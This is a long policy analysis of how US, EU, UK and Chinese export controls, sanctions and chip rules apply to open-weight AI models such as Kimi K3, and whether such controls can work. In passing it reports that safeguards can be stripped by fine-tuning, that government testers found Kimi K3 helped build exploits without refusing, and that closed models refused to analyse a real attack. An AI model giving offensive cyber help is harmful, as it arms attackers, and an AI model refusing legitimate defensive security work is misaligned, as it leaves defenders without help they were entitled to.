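Many companies use Chinese models through American hosts. Airbnb, for example, told Reuters that it ran Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States. If those hosts withdrew K3, their customers could lose access even though their own use was lawful.

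If the US put Moonshot on the Entity List, a host could keep offering K3 and let Moonshot upload public weights, but it could not send Moonshot unpublished software, such as the host's own code for making K3 run faster. If the US added Moonshot to the SDN List, the host would have to stop providing services to Moonshot's account, but it could argue for leaving the existing public weights online.

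K3's licence would create another problem for large commercial hosts. A company that sells access to models and has total revenue above $20 million over 12 months must reach a "separate agreement" with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. SDN sanctions, unlike an Entity List designation, would prohibit that agreement unless OFAC licensed it. A host that already had an agreement couldn't pay Moonshot under it, and a host without one would have to leave K3 out of its service or break K3's licence.

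An import ban could directly prohibit hosting the developer's models. A defence procurement ban would leave a host free to serve other customers, but defence contractors would need to know which of the host's products were based on banned models.

### Bills before Congress

The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced as S. 321 on January 29, 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025), would go much further than any existing restriction. It would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, which could cover downloading K3 even if the user never paid or contacted Moonshot. House members have introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670). Neither bill appears to have become law.

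The annual defence bill is more likely to pass, because Congress approves one every year. The Senate's version for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), came out of committee on June 15. Its section 1651 is titled "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence", which closely follows the title of section 1532. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) described the Senate's version as a committee bill. The full House had passed its own version by then.

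For the startup, the most important question about section 1651 is how the final law defines derivative models, which are models built from another developer's weights. If the ban extended to Moonshot, a broad definition could keep the startup's contract-review model out of defence work, while a narrow one might let contractors use it once the startup had changed K3 enough. Another section of the Senate bill concerns an AI "bill of materials", a list of components that could help contractors find out whether a product contains a Chinese model.

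Congress is also considering measures that would leave Chinese models legal. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Under that approach, the startup could keep using K3, but its customers might ask it to switch.

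## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China treat open models?

The European Union and the United Kingdom leave published software and technology out of their export control lists, much as the United States does, but their sanctions have no equivalent of the Berman Amendment. China encourages open models, but since October 2026 its companies have had to register certain AI technology before exporting it. Under a draft rule, they would also need a licence, granted automatically, to release some new models openly.

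### The exemption Europe shares with the United States

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use items to control. Its members include the United States, the UK, Russia and most of the EU, but not China. Each member applies the agreed controls through its own law, because the arrangement isn't a treaty.

The lists exempt software "in the public domain". An older copy of Wassenaar's *General Software Note* defines this as software or technology made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which is nearly the wording of section 734.7 of the EAR. Under the note, copyright restrictions do not remove this status, although in copyright law "public domain" describes works that nobody owns.

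Privacy International's *Open-source software* says the exemption exists because export controls would be hard to enforce without it. Before governments list an item, they consider whether they can effectively control its export, and they can't effectively control the export of a program anyone may copy.

The EU repeats the exemption in Regulation 2021/821, its main law on dual-use exports. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* describes the European and American positions as similar. When Britain left the EU, it kept its own version of an earlier EU regulation, with the same exemption.

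### Do open weights qualify?

Most European developers don't yet need the exemption, because neither the EU nor the UK list appears to have an entry for general-purpose model weights. Wassenaar members change their shared lists by consensus, and Russia is a member, so a joint control on weights is unlikely soon. But the EU can act alone, as it did in 2025 when it added items such as quantum computers without a Wassenaar agreement.

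If the EU did list weights, lawyers might argue about whether they are software or technology. Wassenaar defines software as programs, meaning instructions for a computer, and technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A file of weights doesn't clearly fit either definition. This probably wouldn't matter for an open model, since the exemption covers both.

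The licence matters more, and programmers were already arguing about it in 1998. In *Wassenaar*, a message to a mailing list, Derr (1998) objected that the GPL itself restricts dissemination. The GPL requires anyone who passes a program on to do so under the same terms. The GNU Project's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* disagrees, saying that copyright alone doesn't remove a program's public-domain status, though it warns that no lawyer had checked this reading. The GNU Project seems to be right, because the GPL's conditions are the terms of a copyright licence.

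The sentence about copyright gives European developers an argument that section 734.7 doesn't spell out for American ones. A laboratory in Paris that forbids users to redistribute its weights could argue that this ban is also a copyright restriction. But then almost any licence term would count as one, and "without restrictions" would mean very little. The argument also fails if copyright doesn't cover weights, and it's uncertain whether it does.

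Another limit on the exemption is that EU authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This rule would be hard to apply to a public download, because the developer can't identify the users. It is more likely to affect a developer who prepares a private version of a model for a foreign military laboratory.

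### European sanctions on Russia

The EU has two main sets of sanctions on Russia. Regulation 269/2014 freezes the assets of listed people and organisations, and Regulation 833/2014 restricts trade and services with the country as a whole.

Under the asset freeze, nobody may make "economic resources" available to a listed person, directly or indirectly. The term covers assets of every kind, including intangible ones, that someone could use to obtain money, goods or services. Unreleased model weights or free computing time could easily qualify. It is less clear whether a public model does, because a listed bank can't sell a file that everyone else can download for free, although it could build a paid service on it.

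The freeze is narrower than an SDN listing because it doesn't prohibit every dealing with the listed person. Sberbank, for example, is on both the EU's and OFAC's lists. If one of its programmers sends an unsolicited patch to a maintainer in Berlin, merging it gives the bank little or nothing. Paying for the patch would be illegal. It's unclear whether detailed advice on improving the patch would count as an economic resource under the definition.

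#### Software and services

Since December 18, 2023, the EU has banned the supply of software for enterprise management, design and manufacture to the Russian government and to companies and other organisations established in Russia, as the European Commission's question-and-answer document *Software* (2024) explains. Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, which contains this ban, also bans IT consultancy for these customers. In October 2025, the EU added AI services and high-performance computing.

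A German company therefore can't install an open model for a retailer in Moscow, even though the retailer could download the files itself. Article 5n doesn't cover services to private individuals, so a German volunteer may still help a student there run the same model.

Other articles of the regulation ban exports of dual-use items to Russia, along with related technical assistance. The public-domain exemption still applies to these bans because the regulation defines dual-use items as those in Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 (RespectUs, *EU*, 2024), and that annex includes the General Software Note.

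Article 5n doesn't define its software in this way, and it appears to have no exception for published programs. A Russian factory that downloads a free design program from a European host may be receiving the kind of software the EU meant to withhold. A general-purpose language model is probably neither enterprise-management nor design software, so the main risk for a model host comes from the services it offers, such as running a model for a Russian company.

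European sanctions, unlike OFAC's, don't make a host liable if it didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them. A host that lets anyone download files without an account can rely on this protection fairly comfortably, but a host with a customer registered as a Moscow engineering firm can't.

#### No exemption for information

In March 2022 the EU banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, including online. RT's French branch sued, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban that July in *RT France v Council*. The Berman Amendment would have made a similar US order under IEEPA very difficult to defend.

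If the EU sanctioned an AI developer, Europeans who used its published models would have no such statute to cite. They could invoke freedom of expression under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but a court can allow proportionate restrictions on that freedom.

#### The British rules

British sanctions work similarly. *Complying with sectoral software sanctions*, a UK government guide, advises that a supplier of software subject to both trade sanctions and export controls needs an exemption or licence under each. A British maintainer who has established that a program is in the public domain for export control purposes therefore still has to check whether sanctions apply.

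The UK is stricter than the EU in two respects. Its trade sanctions often cover anyone "connected with Russia", including individuals who live there, and since 2022 the Treasury has been able to fine people for breaching financial sanctions without showing that they knew of or suspected a breach.

### Would leaving the United States free a foundation from US rules?

Moving abroad, as RISC-V did when it went to Switzerland, would free the foundation itself from some American rules, but not its American staff, directors and funders. If the foundation's servers are in Virginia, users abroad still receive a service from the United States. Payments in dollars usually pass through an American bank, and even a foreign foundation is forbidden to cause that bank to break sanctions. The embargoes on Iran and Cuba also bind foreign companies that Americans own or control.

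The move would help most if a foundation had European staff, servers and money, and could keep its American members out of particular decisions. Few large AI projects could manage this. PyTorch, for example, depends heavily on engineers at American companies.

The foundation would also come under EU sanctions. Moving would do little to help it work with Sberbank, which the EU also sanctions, but would help more with an ordinary programmer in Havana, because the EU has no embargo on Cuba. Since 1996, an EU "blocking statute" has forbidden European companies and organisations to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba, and in 2018 the EU extended the statute to sanctions on Iran. A foundation in Amsterdam that turned away Cuban contributors solely because of the US embargo might be breaking EU law.

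### China's technology catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while President Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, they added technology for recommending content based on users' data. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm along with the app.

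On October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed a much larger expansion. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), their joint Announcement No. 48, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, lists some of the draft's criteria for an advanced model in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. They include training with more than 10²⁶ operations (the figure BIS chose for 4E091), having more than 2 trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. The article doesn't explain how these criteria combine. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises the draft as restricting models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

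The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson explained how the final rules would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad (ifeng, 2026).

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The company had already released it openly | Outside the controls |
| The company releases it openly for the first time | Automatic licence |
| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Inside the controls, but an automatic licence may be available |
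| A foreign customer runs it on local servers | Licence required |
| Foreigners use it through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version runs on users' own devices | Outside the controls |

China's approach would be almost the reverse of the American one. Under the EAR, a developer can publish weights without a licence, but in June 2026 Commerce demanded a licence for access to models that Anthropic hosted. China would require a licence to release weights but not to offer hosted access, though the ministry promises that a company could export almost as soon as it had reported the release.

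Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, which puts it above the size threshold. Its weights would stay outside the controls because Moonshot published them in July, but a new model of the same size would need the automatic licence. BIS's exclusion applies to weights as soon as they are published, whereas China's would cover only weights that are already public.

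#### Models that could not be released at all

The automatic licence is for restricted technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies would not be able to export prohibited technology. The draft would prohibit exporting models of any size trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would be restricted. A developer who has scraped billions of web pages may have trouble proving that none of them contained core or important data.

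The draft also prohibits exporting technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restricts exporting technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A good general coding model may be able to do both. The ministry says most entries have specific technical indicators, which could exclude ordinary models, but officials would still have to decide whether a general ability counts as a prohibited technology. If they decided it did, they could stop an open release without changing the policy of encouraging open source.

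### Will Beijing limit open releases?

So far, officials have decided only to require registration. From October 16 until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first give MOFCOM details of the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. This applies to licensing Chinese technology for use abroad as well as selling it. The form suits a sale to one customer better than a public release, which has no particular recipient or price.

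According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and gone ahead with open releases by October 22. People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so registration was not what first allowed those models to leave China, but it does suggest that the companies treat an open release as something to register. Public comments on the draft closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

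Much of the earlier discussion was speculation. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* cautioned at the time that there were only reported meetings and one unofficial proposal from legal scholars. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Laboratory leaders told visitors at Shanghai's World AI Conference that month that they faced no government pressure to close their models, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

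China has strong reasons to keep releasing open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* argues that open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of advanced chips.

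*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), however, notes that Xi Jinping called for security and control as well as openness in July. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would cause a crackdown, because the state already watches Chinese cyberspace closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is a more plausible cause. The October draft, which Webster had not seen when he wrote the paper, fits his view fairly well, since hacking tools are among the few things it would ban outright.

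The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models but has made clear that it can. That seems right. An automatic licence puts little burden on a developer today, but it lets officials withhold permission later, and they could do so for one company or one kind of model without announcing a ban.

### China's penalties for obeying US lists

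China also has rules against complying with foreign sanctions. Article 12 of its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law prohibits any organisation or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. A victim can sue for compensation in a Chinese court. Under separate rules from January 2021, MOFCOM can order people in China not to comply with specific foreign laws that it considers unjustified, although they may apply for an exemption.

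An American foundation with no office, staff or money in China faces little risk from such a lawsuit. But Chinese law might penalise a foundation with a subsidiary in Shanghai for expelling a Chinese company on OFAC's SDN List, even though US law might require the expulsion.

The foundation would be in a weaker position if it expelled a company that was only on the Entity List, because US law doesn't require expulsion. It would be risking a claim in China over a restriction it had chosen itself. It could reduce that risk by withholding only unpublished items that need a BIS licence and letting the company's engineers keep working in public, although a Chinese court might object even to that.

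## What can these controls achieve against models anyone can download?

No control can remove a model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. A government can still stop a developer from releasing the next one, make large models harder to run, discourage companies from using them, or deny developers the chips they train on. The effect of these measures depends mainly on how soon the people a government fears could get a similar model anyway, which nobody has measured well.

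### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction usually start by arguing that a release is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall published weights and that users can get around a model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. Anthropic switched off two hosted models in one evening in June 2026, but Moonshot could not switch off the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

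Some open models can be misused with little alteration. The Decoder reports that when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, it helped them develop exploits and carry out offensive cyber operations without refusing.

Another argument is that anyone who downloads a model, including a rival company or army, gets the result of its training without paying for it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. Uren expected the Trump administration to put Chinese companies on the Entity List to protect that investment.

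Free models can also create dependence. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares Chinese open models to Huawei's telecommunications business. In her account, China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and benefits when customers can't easily leave.

### The case against

Opponents answer that a country that restricts its own open models would mostly change whose models people use. An essay on Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't build advanced models themselves, and that many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would build on Chinese models instead.

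According to another Just Security essay, export controls would also require developers to check who their users were, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

These controls could also deprive defenders and researchers of open models. After closed models refused to analyse the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face used Zhipu's model and ran it in-house, which kept the evidence away from outside companies. But one incident is not enough to tell how often closed models refuse legitimate security work. Hugging Face itself recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model on their own machines as a fallback.

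Supporters of restriction can reply that a laboratory could give a model to trusted defenders without releasing it to everyone. They can also point out that Chinese models may not always be available because, as Webster notes, Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with control. If the foreign substitute is weaker or arrives later, defenders gain time to repair their software.

Opponents reply to the permanence argument that an irreversible release does little extra harm if equally capable models are already public. This seems right, and it means the argument is strongest for the first open model with a particular dangerous ability and much weaker for the tenth. An essay in Lawfare disputes that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. Ball's worry about investment is plausible, because cheap open models could cut the profits of closed laboratories. But lower profits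 are not in themselves a security risk, and the laboratories' customers benefit from lower prices.

### Did the June 2026 shutdown push users to open models?

The use of open models grew quickly in the summer of 2026, though it is unclear how much the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contributed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two months before late August as a breakout period. By then Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

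The comparison is between one company's August figure and another's March figure, so it doesn't show that open models had overtaken closed ones. It also includes no figure for Fireworks just before the shutdown. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out the same summer, and many customers may have switched because these models were good and cheap.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the government's retreat as evidence that it could not sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Their availability may have been part of the reason, but the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had added safeguards, so the retreat doesn't prove that the restriction was unsustainable.

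There is better evidence that Chinese companies lead in open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight releases, and all four of its 2026 entries come from Zhipu or Moonshot. The last American entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025. Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter in October 2026 also supports this, but a ranking doesn't measure share of all AI use, and OpenRouter's figures leave out both ChatGPT's users and companies that run Chinese weights on their own machines.

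### How far behind are open models?

Most recent estimates put the best open models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. This lag usually means how old a closed model is when an open model that matches it is released.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the gap between open-weight and frontier models had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), from the research group Epoch AI, uses Epoch's own cyber index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) considers the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) tracks when open models reached scores that closed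 models had achieved earlier.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---:|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores of Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

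These estimates use different tests, so the last rows don't show that the gap shrank between July and December. A short average lag can also hide a large gap in one ability, as Kimi K3's failure at the most serious break-ins showed.

Price also matters. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model would therefore cost as much as one with Opus. The estimates use advertised prices and leave out the attacker's own labour, so a real attack would cost more.

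If these gaps persist, keeping the best closed weights secret gives defenders a few months before a comparable open model appears. To gain more time, a government would have to slow down the developers of open models.

### Who is delayed when a laboratory withholds a model?

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when a few months' delay is worth having. In the model, a laboratory has built an AI system useful for both attack and defence. It can keep the system on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

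Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software, can also find substitutes but may take longer. Opportunistic attackers have few alternatives to a public release.

If the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute, each group at its own constant rate of λ a year, so a group's average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's main example sets λ at 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

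The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). After one year, it is 39 percent for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. If the system was equally useful to both groups, publishing it at the start would therefore have given the defenders more new capability on average. With rates of 0.2 for the attackers and 1.5 for the defenders, publishing instead adds about 3.7 times as much capability for the attackers as for the defenders.

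Commey compares the four policies by adding up each one's benefits, such as privacy and competition, and subtracting the expected harm. Commey also subtracts a one-time penalty for publishing weights, because nobody can recall them. The table gives each policy's score in the main example (higher is better). Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and the last column shows how often each policy came out best.

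| Policy | Score in the main example | Best policy in |
|---|---:|---:|
| Head start for defenders, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% of combinations |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Access only through the laboratory | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards can be worth having even though sophisticated attackers remove them, because they may still deter casual misuse. Keeping the weights secret is more often the best option when there would be many opportunistic attackers. It was the best option in only 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest quarter.

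A head start helps only if defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11 percent of the time.

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, so the percentages in the table are not probabilities. When he widened the input ranges, the share of combinations in which keeping the weights secret came out ahead rose from 18.3 to 32.3 percent. The estimates of how far open models trail don't supply the missing rates, because they show when a comparable model appeared, not when a particular group could use it.

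The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. A release like Kimi K3 gives both groups the same files on the same day, so the difference between them depends on who can run the released model and put it to use.

Commey analyzes a laboratory's decision whether to publish a model, but one case also applies to a government sanctioning a foreign developer. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding another model doesn't reduce the state's capability and may leave defenders with fewer tools. The restriction is then justified only if it prevents enough misuse by others, or enough lasting harm, to outweigh what the defenders lose. American limits on using Kimi K3 would raise the same problem, since the Chinese government would still have the model.

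### Where can a control still work?

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". A government could try to control at least four things: models before their release, the companies that host them, their commercial use, and the supply of computing power.

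#### Before release

Of these measures, only stopping a release can keep the weights from everyone, including criminals. But the US government can readily stop releases only by developers within its reach, and many of the leading ones are in China. By Raschka's measure, blocking Amazon Ergo would have withheld a weaker model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Ergo might still have been better at some particular dangerous task.

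On November 19, 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the EAR's only entry written for model weights, 4E091, which the government had never enforced (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The repeal removes the risk that a developer with a very large gated model would need a licence under 4E091. To control weights now, Commerce would need a new rule or another is-informed letter, and any attempt to cover published weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

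#### Hosting

People who can download a model may not be able to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital or a volunteer project is likely to have. Most people who want to use the full model therefore need a hosting company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. Truth on the Market argues that such companies are often best placed to act against misuse.

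A control on hosts would affect many ordinary users but relatively few of the attackers governments fear most. A state agency can buy its own chips, and a criminal group may find a host in another country. Smaller models also don't need a host. The smaller version of gpt-oss, for example, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have.

#### Commercial use

Procurement bans and disclosure rules affect companies that want to keep their contracts and obey the law. They could reduce American dependence on Chinese developers, which is Sharma's concern, and cost those developers some income. They would do almost nothing to stop a hacker from using a private copy.

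These measures also need exceptions for security work. A company that couldn't use a Chinese model at all would lose the option Hugging Face relied on, unless it had an equally good model from elsewhere.

#### Computing power

Chip controls affect foreign developers before they have trained their next model. Chinese companies had been getting around the existing controls by renting American chips in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) says that the November rule is meant to prevent this, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

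Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a place under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing capacity. Linked data centres that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them.

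The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Someone who transfers them for a prohibited use may need a licence, and data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get one, or they may "face future export restrictions". The rule mostly restricts where the hardware goes, which avoids some of the dispute over whether using a computer remotely counts as an export. The licensing requirement for existing data centres comes closer to regulating remote use, and companies may challenge it. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the rule.

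#### Is the rule delaying Chinese models?

Early reports of delays don't yet show that the chip rule caused them. Anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One of them partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release from the end of the year to early 2027 or later.

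If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, which hasn't happened, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more.

If the forecast came true, the effect could be considerable. Suppose Moonshot releases a model three months behind the best closed ones. If its next release takes six months, the old model will be nine months behind by then, and if it takes a year, 15 months behind. Other open developers could fill the gap, but many of them are also Chinese and would face the same shortage.

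Chinese companies can also try to do more with fewer chips. In late November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. The company plans to give GLM-5.5 about three trillion parameters. If its claim about the new design proves true in use, a shortage of computing power would delay Zhipu less than that size might suggest.

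Chip controls still seem the most promising way to slow foreign open models, because they don't require recalling published models or getting developers to cooperate. But they restrict a Chinese company whether it wants to train an open model, train a closed one or run a translation service. They also have no effect on models already published, such as Kimi K3.

### What could governments do instead of a ban?

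Several proposals call for assessing each model before its release. Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on a risk assessment, so that a developer could share a riskier model with fewer people. An essay on Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. It also objects to the government leaving open models out of its own risk review.

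Commey proposes a more specific review. Before deciding on a release, the reviewer would list the groups affected, estimate how soon each could get a substitute, and work out what defenders could protect in the meantime. The reviewer would reopen the decision if a comparable model were released abroad. This is better than relying on capability alone, because two equally capable models can have very different effects if only one has close substitutes. But it would require information that governments mostly lack.

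Reviews before release can't bind a laboratory in Beijing. Testing standards reach further because an American host or customer can test a Chinese model after downloading it. If a test showed that a model was easy to trick with hidden instructions, a hospital could choose another. But standards don't protect the public from someone who uses a model to cause harm, because that person has no reason to follow them.

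In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to build safer open models. Good American models would give companies and foreign governments an alternative to Chinese ones. They would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because people could remove their safeguards too, and Kimi K3 would still be available.

Governments can also help defenders directly. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them to the people who can fix them. This would help defend against attackers using either open or closed models. The White House said the work had begun, but did not say whether flaws were being fixed faster.

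Some of these measures could fail against an unusually dangerous model. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the blog dri.es, argues that a government should be able to block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. This limit is sensible, but officials would have to apply it before the model's release, when they would have the least evidence of how people would use it.
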